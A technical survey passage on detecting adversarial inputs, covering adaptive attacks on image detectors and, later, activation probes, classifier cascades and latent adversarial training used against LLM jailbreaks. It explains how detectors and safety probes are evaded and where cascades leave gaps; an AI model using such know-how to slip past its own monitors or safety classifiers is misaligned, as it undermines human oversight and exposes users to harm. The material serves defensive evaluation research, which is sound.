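$J_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label, and $J_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the verdict "adversarial". Raising both losses makes the classifier mislabel the image and the detector classify it as clean. The weight $\sigma$ ranges from 0, where the attack targets only the classifier, to 1, where it targets only the detector. During training, the attack altered each image with probability 0.5 and drew $\sigma$ at random, so the detector was trained on attacks that weighted the two losses in many different ways.

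The attack adds only the signs of the gradients, so the two losses don't need similar scales. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, a pixel value moves by 0.25 per step when the signs agree and by 0.1 in the classifier's direction when they don't. Metzen and colleagues found that small steps were essential. With $\alpha = 1$ and a limit of 1 per pixel value, even pixel values for which the signs disagree would reach the limit in three steps, and the detector's gradient would have little effect.

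The tests on CIFAR-10 covered eleven values of $\sigma$ and counted only images that fooled the classifier. At $\sigma = 0.3$ and $0.4$, a detector trained on fixed attacks performed close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. The detector trained in the loop was more than 70% accurate at every $\sigma$.

This was a clear improvement, but the test was mild. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1 on the 255-point scale, an eighth of the usual limit, and the detector had trained on the same attack. If clean and adversarial images count equally, a detector that flags 10% of clean images and 50% of adversarial ones has an accuracy of 70%. A real attacker could also try all eleven weights on each image and submit a result that the detector misses, so accuracy against that attacker could be well below the lowest of the eleven figures.

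Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the trained detector was harder to fool. Training may have reduced the number of images that fool both networks, or it may have scattered them so irregularly that gradient-based attacks struggle to find them. In the second case, the images would still exist, and part of the detector's score would come from obscured gradients.

### Training until the attack fails

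A defender can collect old attacks instead of discarding them after each batch. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hwang and Shin, 2019) trained one variational autoencoder per class. Each encoder produces two latent codes, one for clean images of the class and one for adversarial images that imitate that class. The system flags an image if the second code fits that image much better than it fits clean images of the predicted class.

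To train the autoencoder for "8", the defender alters images of other digits until the system accepts them as 8s, adds them to a growing set, and retrains on the whole set. The defender repeats this until the attack finds no more such images. Joe and colleagues argue that the defender must eventually win because a model of finite size has finitely many weaknesses. But there can still be far too many to work through, and retraining can create new ones. Hosseini and colleagues' detector still failed against a fresh attack after 25 rounds of retraining.

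Joe and colleagues attacked the finished system with an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, which succeeded on 28% to 32% of MNIST images and 18% to 19% of images from five Fashion-MNIST classes. The changes were large, roughly 38 to 48 levels per pixel on the 255-point scale. Some changed the subject of the image, for example by making sneakers look like sandals.

These success rates are probably too low, because an attack counted as a success only if the altered image looked less adversarial than the average clean image and also fitted the class better than average. Many clean images would fail that test, so a detector set to accept 95% of clean images would let through many of the attacks that Joe and colleagues counted as failures.

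### A verifier that checks the classifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a full second classifier, the verifier, as their detector. It starts as a copy of the deployed classifier, which stays fixed while the verifier trains. If the deployed classifier labels an altered image of a truck "frog", the verifier should still label it "truck" and give "frog" little probability.

The method uses hidden activations only during training, to make the attacks harder. For each class, the defender collects activations from the classifier's last eight sizeable layers on clean images of the class and adversarial images aimed at it. The defender keeps the activations that best separate the two groups, up to 256 of them. Their medians and typical spreads on clean images form the class's activation signature. A penalty $P(u, r)$ is high when image $u$ is far from the signature of class $r$ or when another class's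 signature fits it about as well.

For each training image $x$ with correct label $y$, the defender picks a wrong label $r$ and looks for the image

$$\tilde{x} \approx \arg\min_{u \in x + \mathcal{S}} \; \ell(f(u), r) - \ell(g(u), y) + 0.05\,P(u, r)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the output probabilities of the classifier and the verifier, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a network gives a label high probability. The first term makes the classifier say "frog", the second makes the verifier lose sight of the truck, and the third makes the activations resemble a real frog's. The search takes seven PGD steps with the usual limit of 8 per pixel value.

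The verifier then learns by minimising the average of

$$\ell(g(x), y) + 1.5\,\ell(g(\tilde{x}), y) + 0.5\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x)\,\Vert\,g(x)\right)$$

The first two terms train the verifier to label both the clean and the altered image correctly. The loss $\ell$ uses slightly softened labels to discourage overconfidence. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verifier's probabilities on the clean image are from the classifier's.

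The training attack only pushes the verifier away from "truck". To pass the detector, an attacker needs the verifier to support "frog" in particular, so the training attack doesn't quite match the one the detector has to resist.

### The rejection rule

In use, each image goes once through each network. If the classifier's label is $\hat{y}$, the suspicion score is

$$A(x) = 1 - g_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

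or one minus the verifier's probability for that label. Each label has its own threshold, set so that 95% of the clean calibration images with that label pass. If the verifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9, and a frog threshold of 0.8 leads to rejection.

The thresholds have to be loose because the verifier is less accurate than the classifier. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%. The verifier therefore disagreed with a correct classifier on at least 7.7% of the images, but the system rejected only 5.6%, so at least 2% must have passed even though the verifier gave another label a higher probability. An attacker can use the same leeway, and needs only to make the verifier's probability for "frog" high enough to pass, even if another label's is higher.

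### Results under adaptive attack

Vashagh and Razavi-Far made 1,000 successful adversarial images for each test, 100 for every wrong label on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over three training runs. The bypass rates include only successful attacks.

| Dataset | AUC, PGD | Bypass rate, PGD | AUC, $L_2$ attack | Bypass rate, $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57.2% | 0.65 | 95.6% |
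| SVHN | 0.81 | 56.9% | 0.72 | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51.3% | 0.88 | 37.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector missed more than half of the PGD attacks and nearly all of the $L_2$ attacks. The AUC of 0.65 for the $L_2$ attacks makes the detector look better than it was. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught only 2.7% of these attacks, so it flagged clean images more often than attacked ones.

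Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the weak result to the unfamiliar type of perturbation, but the $L_2$ attack could also make much larger changes than the PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, the PGD limit allows an $L_2$ length of at most 1.74, while the limit for the $L_2$ attack was 3.0. Assuming both limits use pixel values from 0 to 1, every image within the PGD limit was also within the $L_2$ limit, along with many others.

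STL-10 fits this explanation. Its photographs are larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, so the PGD limit allows an $L_2$ length of 5.2, and a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight. The paper doesn't give the image size it used, but the system took about four times as long per image on STL-10, which suggests that the images were larger.

Two other $L_\infty$ attacks that the verifier hadn't trained on gave almost the same results as PGD, with bypass rates of 57.5% and 57.1% on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far read this as a sign that the verifier generalises. But all three attacks follow gradients towards the same two goals under the same limit, so the similar results mostly show that PGD was about as effective at finding bypasses as the other two.

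### What made the difference

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors, each through its own score. Two were a logistic regression on hidden activations and a Mahalanobis distance. The other two used only the classifier's output: the top softmax probability, and the energy, a score computed from all the logits.

| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Bypass rate, CIFAR-10 | Bypass rate, SVHN | Bypass rate, STL-10 |
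|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.01 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Energy | 0.02 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Top softmax probability | 0.03 | 99% | 97% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis detector was a weak version because its diagonal covariance matrix leaves out correlations between activations. In the earlier example with two neurons, it would give the real frog and the altered truck the same squared distance, 3.6. A detector with a full covariance matrix would be a fairer comparison, though an attacker can follow its gradient just as easily.

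None of the four other detectors had been trained against adaptive attacks, so the table can't show whether the verifier did better because of its design or its training. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, removing adaptive training cut the verifier's AUC from 0.82 to 0.01 and raised its bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%, which made it no better than the simple detectors.

The activation signatures made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the average AUC against PGD from 0.83 to 0.79 and raised the bypass rate from 51% to 57%. The pattern was the same on SVHN. However, they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

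The strongest detector in this comparison doesn't read the protected network's hidden activations when it runs, and it also worked better when trained without them. It is essentially an adversarially trained classifier, and the system compares its output with that of an ordinary classifier.

### Detectors without adaptive training

*GraphRectify*, also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, deals with a problem for detectors that do read activations. If the operator replaces the classifier, the activations change and the old detector stops working.

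*GraphRectify* condenses the activations at four stages of a classifier into four lists of 128 numbers. A graph network, which processes items together with the links between them, compares the lists and produces the suspicion score. When the classifier changes, the defender keeps the graph network and trains only a new conversion from activations to lists, plus a small correction guided by the old classifier's lists for the same image. Both classifiers must therefore run on every image.

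The transferred detector had an average AUC of 0.877 against attacks on the classifier and detector together, across three image datasets and three changes of network, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the transferred one.

These AUCs look far too high for detectors trained only on oblivious PGD. In the verifier study, a logistic regression on activations had an AUC of 0.03 when attacked directly on CIFAR-10.

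A possible reason is that the longer attacks failed to find the best images available to them. The transferred detector's AUC was 0.836 against a single-step attack, 0.874 against 20-step PGD and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. All three attacks had the same limit, so the 100-step attacker could have done better by submitting the single-step images. The 0.836 is therefore only an upper bound on the AUC under a strong attack.

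The attacks fooled the classifier, reducing its accuracy to 9%. They may have used too much of the allowed perturbation for this and too little for evading the detector, since *GraphRectify* gave both goals a fixed weight of 1 in every test.

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) describes a detector trained without adversarial images. Several "student" networks learn to reproduce the features that a "teacher", a pre-trained ResNet-18, computes on clean images. The students should imitate the teacher badly on an unusual image, so the suspicion score is the difference between the students and the teacher. Under direct attack, this detector still worked on two of four image collections, while three older detectors failed on all four.

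The thesis describes the attack inconsistently. The attack's objective is the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label minus the suspicion score. According to the text, the attacker minimises this objective, which would raise the suspicion score. The update formula instead increases the objective, which would lower the score but also push the image away from the wrong label. The formula would make sense if the loss used the correct label, and Rojas may have run that version. The positive result needs to be tested with an independent attack before anyone relies on it.

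### Checking a claim against robust classifiers

Tramèr proved that a detector robust up to distance $\epsilon$ can be converted into a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$, though the classifier would be too slow to run. Robustness results for detectors can therefore be compared with those for classifiers, which are better understood.

Handwritten digits show why the distance halves. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn a 3 and an 8 into the same uniform grey square. No classifier can label both correctly, but a detector can reject grey squares. If each change is at most 0.25, the strokes stay brighter than the background, and a classifier may be able to tell the digits apart.

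Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in each group but correct only one.

To apply the theorem, one needs the detector's robust accuracy, the share of images for which two things hold. The system must accept the clean image with the right label, and it must not accept any altered image within $\epsilon$ with a wrong one. Most papers don't report this number, so Tramèr bounds it from below:

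$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \left(\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{error on clean images}\right)$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses. For example, JTLA, the detector that combines nearest neighbours at all layers, missed at most 19% of adaptive $L_2$ attacks of length up to 4 on CIFAR-10. It had 20% false positives and a 5% error rate on clean images, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists that is right 56% of the time under attacks of length 2, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of was right 10% of the time.

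The table shows the same check applied to other detectors. The figures are Tramèr's, except for the verifier's robust accuracy, which is calculated from its published error rates.

| Detector and dataset | Limit $\epsilon$ | Claimed robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
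| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds test, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Verifier, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 30% | 79% |

The first three claims imply classifiers better than any that existed when Tramèr made the comparison in 2021. Classifiers have improved since, so the last column needs updating before anyone uses it to assess a new detector.

The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues passes the check, but later attacks reduced its detection rate to almost zero. A claim can therefore pass the check and still be false, though one that fails probably rests on weak attacks.

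The robustness claimed for the verifier is easy to believe because it is modest. The bound counts some images twice, but even without the double counting, robust accuracy would be at most about 40%. Mądry and colleagues' classifier reached 45.8% in 2017 under the same limit, and the best classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, both without rejecting any inputs. These classifiers were larger or had more training data than the verifier, which was trained on half of CIFAR-10's training images.

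A verifier lets the operator keep an ordinary classifier, which is more accurate than a robust one, but rejecting clean images can remove most of that advantage. If the system rejects 5% of clean images, a classifier that is right 99.5% of the time will answer correctly on only about 95% of them, compared with 93.6% for Bunzel's most robust classifier.

### How much a detector can add

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if the classifier's label changes anywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of it.

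Suppose an attacker changes an image of a truck by at most $\epsilon$ and the classifier labels the result "frog". The point halfway between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier is robust around the original, so it labels the halfway point "truck". The detector rejects the altered image because it finds this point nearby with a different label. It also rejects every clean image where the classifier isn't robust, so it can lose a lot of accuracy on clean images.

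Detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in distance. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this relationship. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and one detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for changes up to 8/255.

The same comparison explains part of the verifier's failure against $L_2$ attacks of length 3.0. The best classifier Tramèr found for attacks about half as long was right only 30% of the time, so a detector was unlikely to do much better at 3.0 without a breakthrough in robust classification.

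### What a credible test requires

The attack has to target the score the detector uses. A defender who changes or retrains the detector has to attack it again, because detecting images made to fool the old version is little evidence that the new one resists attack. The attacker also has to choose the loss carefully, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on the dropout detector showed. Trying several weights in the loss, and keeping the best result for each image, guards against one bad choice.

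Papers should also report the attack's success rate alongside the detection rate. With $\sigma$ close to 1, Metzen's attacker can pass the detector by leaving the image unchanged, which doesn't fool the classifier. Metzen and colleagues therefore left out images that the classifier still labelled correctly. But this can hide how rarely an attack works, since 1,000 successes could come from 1,020 attempts or 50,000. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that between 96.4% and almost 100% of their attacks fooled the classifier, and they checked that every image stayed within its limit. A detector paper should also give the bypass rate at a low false-positive rate, or the robust accuracy used in Tramèr's check, which can't be calculated from an AUC alone.

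The test should cover several types of perturbation at several sizes, including sizes smaller than those used in training. Since $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ limits aren't directly comparable, the paper should report how large a change each allows the attacker to make. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a detector failed because the attack was unfamiliar or because it was stronger.

Finally, the tester has to check that the search itself worked. Giving an attack more steps or a looser limit shouldn't make it weaker, though more steps did for *GraphRectify*. If the limit is loose enough, the attacker can replace the truck with a real photograph of a frog, which a detector with 5% false positives will accept about 95% of the time.

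JTLA's test on MNIST fails this last check. It allowed changes of length 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so for a typical image the attacker could have submitted that other image instead. At 20% false positives, clean digits pass about 80% of the time, but the test's attack got past the detector at most 5% of the time.

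## Detectors on the hidden states of language models

Companies that offer large language models now run latent-space detectors, usually called probes, on live traffic. Developers train these probes to recognise harmful content, disguised or not, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, whereas many image detectors flag activations that look unusual. The adversarial inputs here are jailbreaks, prompts written to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse.

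### How a linear probe scores text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer. These activations also depend on the tokens before, so they can reflect what a whole sentence means. If $h_t$ is the list for token $t$, a linear probe computes

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

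The developer runs labelled examples through the model and fits the weights $w$ and offset $b$ so that $p_t$ is high for harmful text and low for harmless text. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

Real models have thousands of activations per token, but suppose there are three, with $w = (1.5, -1, 2)$ and $b = -4$. A token in a harmful request has the activations $(2, -1, 0.5)$, so its score is $3 + 1 + 1 - 4 = 1$ and its probability is 0.73. A token in ordinary text has the activations $(1, 2, 0.5)$, which give a score of −3.5 and a probability of 0.03.

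The probe then has to combine the scores of all the tokens. Suppose 20 adjacent tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score −3.5. The average is −3.41, which gives a probability of 0.03, so the prompt passes. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but would also flag any text with one suspicious word. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training. The highest window in the example scores 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. If only one token had scored 1, the highest window would score −3.2, which gives a probability of 0.04.

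Training is harder because each label covers a whole conversation, while the probe has to score it as the model writes. A harmful conversation may begin harmlessly, and its first tokens shouldn't count as harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues weight the loss at each position $t$ by $e^{\bar{z}_t}$, where $\bar{z}_t$ is the score of the window at that position. A window that scores 1 gets about 90 times the weight of one that scores −3.5, so a low-scoring, harmless opening has little influence on training.

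This weighting can make a probe depend on a few technical words that also appear in legitimate chemistry and biology. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) instead average the eight highest-scoring windows and penalise uneven scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to the earlier method. Since a detection rate cannot exceed 100%, the earlier probe must have had a detection rate below 74% at that threshold, despite its AUC of 0.974.

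The eight windows don't necessarily contain separate evidence, though, because neighbouring windows overlap and one very high-scoring token raises 16 of them at once. The penalty may therefore matter more than the averaging.

Researchers also disagree about how many layers a probe needs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got their best results from all layers together. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that the score rises steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts but stays flat or oscillates for harmless ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reads only the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, were 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. The paper leaves robustness to adversarial attacks for future work.

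### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google has deployed probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The researchers trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. The long prompts from ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

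| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Legitimate security questions flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe with windows | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
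| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The first probe missed almost every long attack because averaging diluted the signal, as in the example above. The second found them but also flagged more than an eighth of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected the attention probe, which is nonlinear, for further tests. It passes each token's activations through a small network, averages the results within ten-token windows using learned weights, and takes the highest average.

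This probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. In Kramár and colleagues' results, their best probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperforms all of the language-model classifiers.

In a service that receives a million ordinary short prompts a day, the attention probe would wrongly flag about 7,000. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a language model. When 8% of prompts were sent on, the cascade had a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

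### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and answers. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and refused an extra 0.38% of sampled conversations. Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model. They put the probe's compute at about 0.1% of the main model's, an illustrative figure because the true one is confidential.

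The newer system runs a linear probe on every conversation. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a system that used a probe with three that did not. Testers tried to get detailed answers to dangerous questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight questions.

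| System | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

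The probe greatly reduces the extra computation the system needs. Applying the 3.5% to the first system's 23.7% overhead gives about 0.8% extra computation, close to the 1% that Anthropic reports. Anthropic stresses that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the table gives the starting rate as 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less.

In a million conversations, the new system would refuse 500 and send about 55,000 to the second classifier. Some of those 500 may be harmful, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

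The evidence that it is also more secure is weaker. Testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time if it were only as secure as the cascade without a probe, and about 12% of the time if it were only as secure as the oldest system. The testers could adapt to the system's responses, but they attacked it through text, without the gradients that white-box attackers of image detectors use.

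In a cascade, the stronger classifier never checks a prompt that the first stage does not flag, a weakness that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe.

According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor the Sol and Terra models on sensitive topics, and these classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI also reports that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before and can inconvenience harmless users.

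### What changes when the input is text

PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but in text its small steps lead to points between tokens that no typed text can produce. An attacker therefore has to search among whole tokens, which is slower. *MixAT* (2025) describes some attacks on language models that rephrase the whole prompt and others that use gradients to choose individual tokens.

A jailbreak can be much longer than the plain request and look nothing like it, as long as the answer is still useful to the attacker. Researchers state robustness claims about image detectors for changes up to a distance $\epsilon$. The same kind of claim about a language model's detector therefore covers only a small part of what a user can type.

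Disguising a request from a probe may be harder than disguising it from a separate text filter, because the model has to decode the request's meaning to answer it. He, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned models to communicate in character-level ciphers, and probes trained on the original models still detected harmful requests, with AUCs of about 0.99. But the experiment did not include users trying to fool the probes. Adaptive attackers have defeated detectors of this kind, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own techniques do not significantly reduce such attackers' success.

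The attacker's access to the model matters even more. A user of a hosted model normally sends and receives only text, and can't read or change the activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can do both. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that they can also alter the continuous numbers that represent each token, which is much more effective than changing text. But they don't need to fool a probe, because they can run the model without it. A downloaded model includes only the protections built into its parameters.

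### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training tries to build in that protection. The defender perturbs the model's hidden activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Let $f_\theta$ be the model's early layers and $g_\theta$ the rest. For a prompt $x_i$ with a desired answer $y_i$, such as a refusal, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i\right),\, y_i\right)$$

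The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the desired answer little probability. The inner maximisation uses PGD to find the perturbation $\delta_i$ that increases $L$ the most, and the outer minimisation updates the parameters to restore the desired answer. For example, with a radius $\epsilon$ of 2, PGD's projection shortens $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, to $(1.2, 1.6)$.

The defender trains against a simulated attacker who can edit the activations directly, which a hosted model's users can't do. This speeds up training, because following gradients through activations is much faster than searching for new jailbreak prompts. It may also protect against prompts the defender has never seen, if they change the activations in ways the training covered.

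Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used latent adversarial training to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input, without knowing the triggers. The method also helped against types of attack not used in training. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the token representations at the model's input instead of its hidden activations, and this also made the model more robust to attacks made of real text.

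Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the simulated attacker a specific goal. Their perturbation makes a chosen harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$ more likely:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\left(g_\theta\left(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta\right),\, \tilde{y}_i\right)$$

They perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt tokens. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model by Meta, and its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

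| Training | Rewritten requests | Answer begun by the attacker | Optimised suffix | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The last model was also trained on perturbed token representations, so the table can't show how much the hidden layers contributed. On the older Llama-2, the combined method matched or beat training on freshly optimised jailbreaks on all but one measure, with less than 1/700 of the computation.

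Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether latent adversarial training protects a model against someone who can retrain it, such as a user of an open-weight model. They made models forget dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. Retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average without latent adversarial training and 59.9% with it, so the protection was modest.

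### Newer work on training the model

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on perturbations that no text could produce should help against text attacks. It proves, for a simplified model, that a bound on the error under text attacks falls as the radius of the training perturbations grows. In practice, the radius is limited because the model must also work on ordinary prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their radius by trial and error.

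*MixAT* trains on some real text attacks as well as continuous ones. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves on training with continuous attacks alone and takes about as long.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that changing the activations of models trained to refuse harmful requests could still make them answer. It collected 4,862 such cases across eight models. Layer-wise adversarial patch training, the remedy it proposed, made the models more resistant to these changes without harming their general performance. For a hosted model, resistance to jailbreak prompts matters more and has to be measured separately.

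### Hardening the model or the detector

Latent adversarial training changes how the model answers but doesn't make a probe harder to fool. It may also shift the activations the probe was fitted to, so the developer has to retest the probe after training.

A defender could apply the same min-max idea to the probe. For a linear probe, the worst perturbation again points against the weights, so the inner problem has an exact solution:

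$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; w\cdot(h+\delta) + b = w\cdot h + b - \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$$

In the earlier example, $\lVert w\rVert$ is about 2.7 and the harmful token scores 1, so an activation change of length 0.37 is enough to lower its probability to 0.5. Training against such changes pushes harmful examples further above the threshold and harmless ones further below it. This training does not protect against a prompt that moves the activations further than $\epsilon$. Kramár and colleagues and He, Sel and colleagues instead improved their probes by changing the training data and how the probes combine token scores.

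A harmful answer reaches the user of a hosted model only if the model gives it and the detector misses it. Suppose 5% of jailbreaks get a harmful answer from the model and the detector misses 10% of all jailbreaks. Then 0.5% would succeed if the two failures were independent, but 5% would succeed if the detector missed every jailbreak that worked on the model. Testing the model and the detector separately can't distinguish these cases. OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6, for example, tests the model without its production classifiers, so it measures only the model's own resistance.
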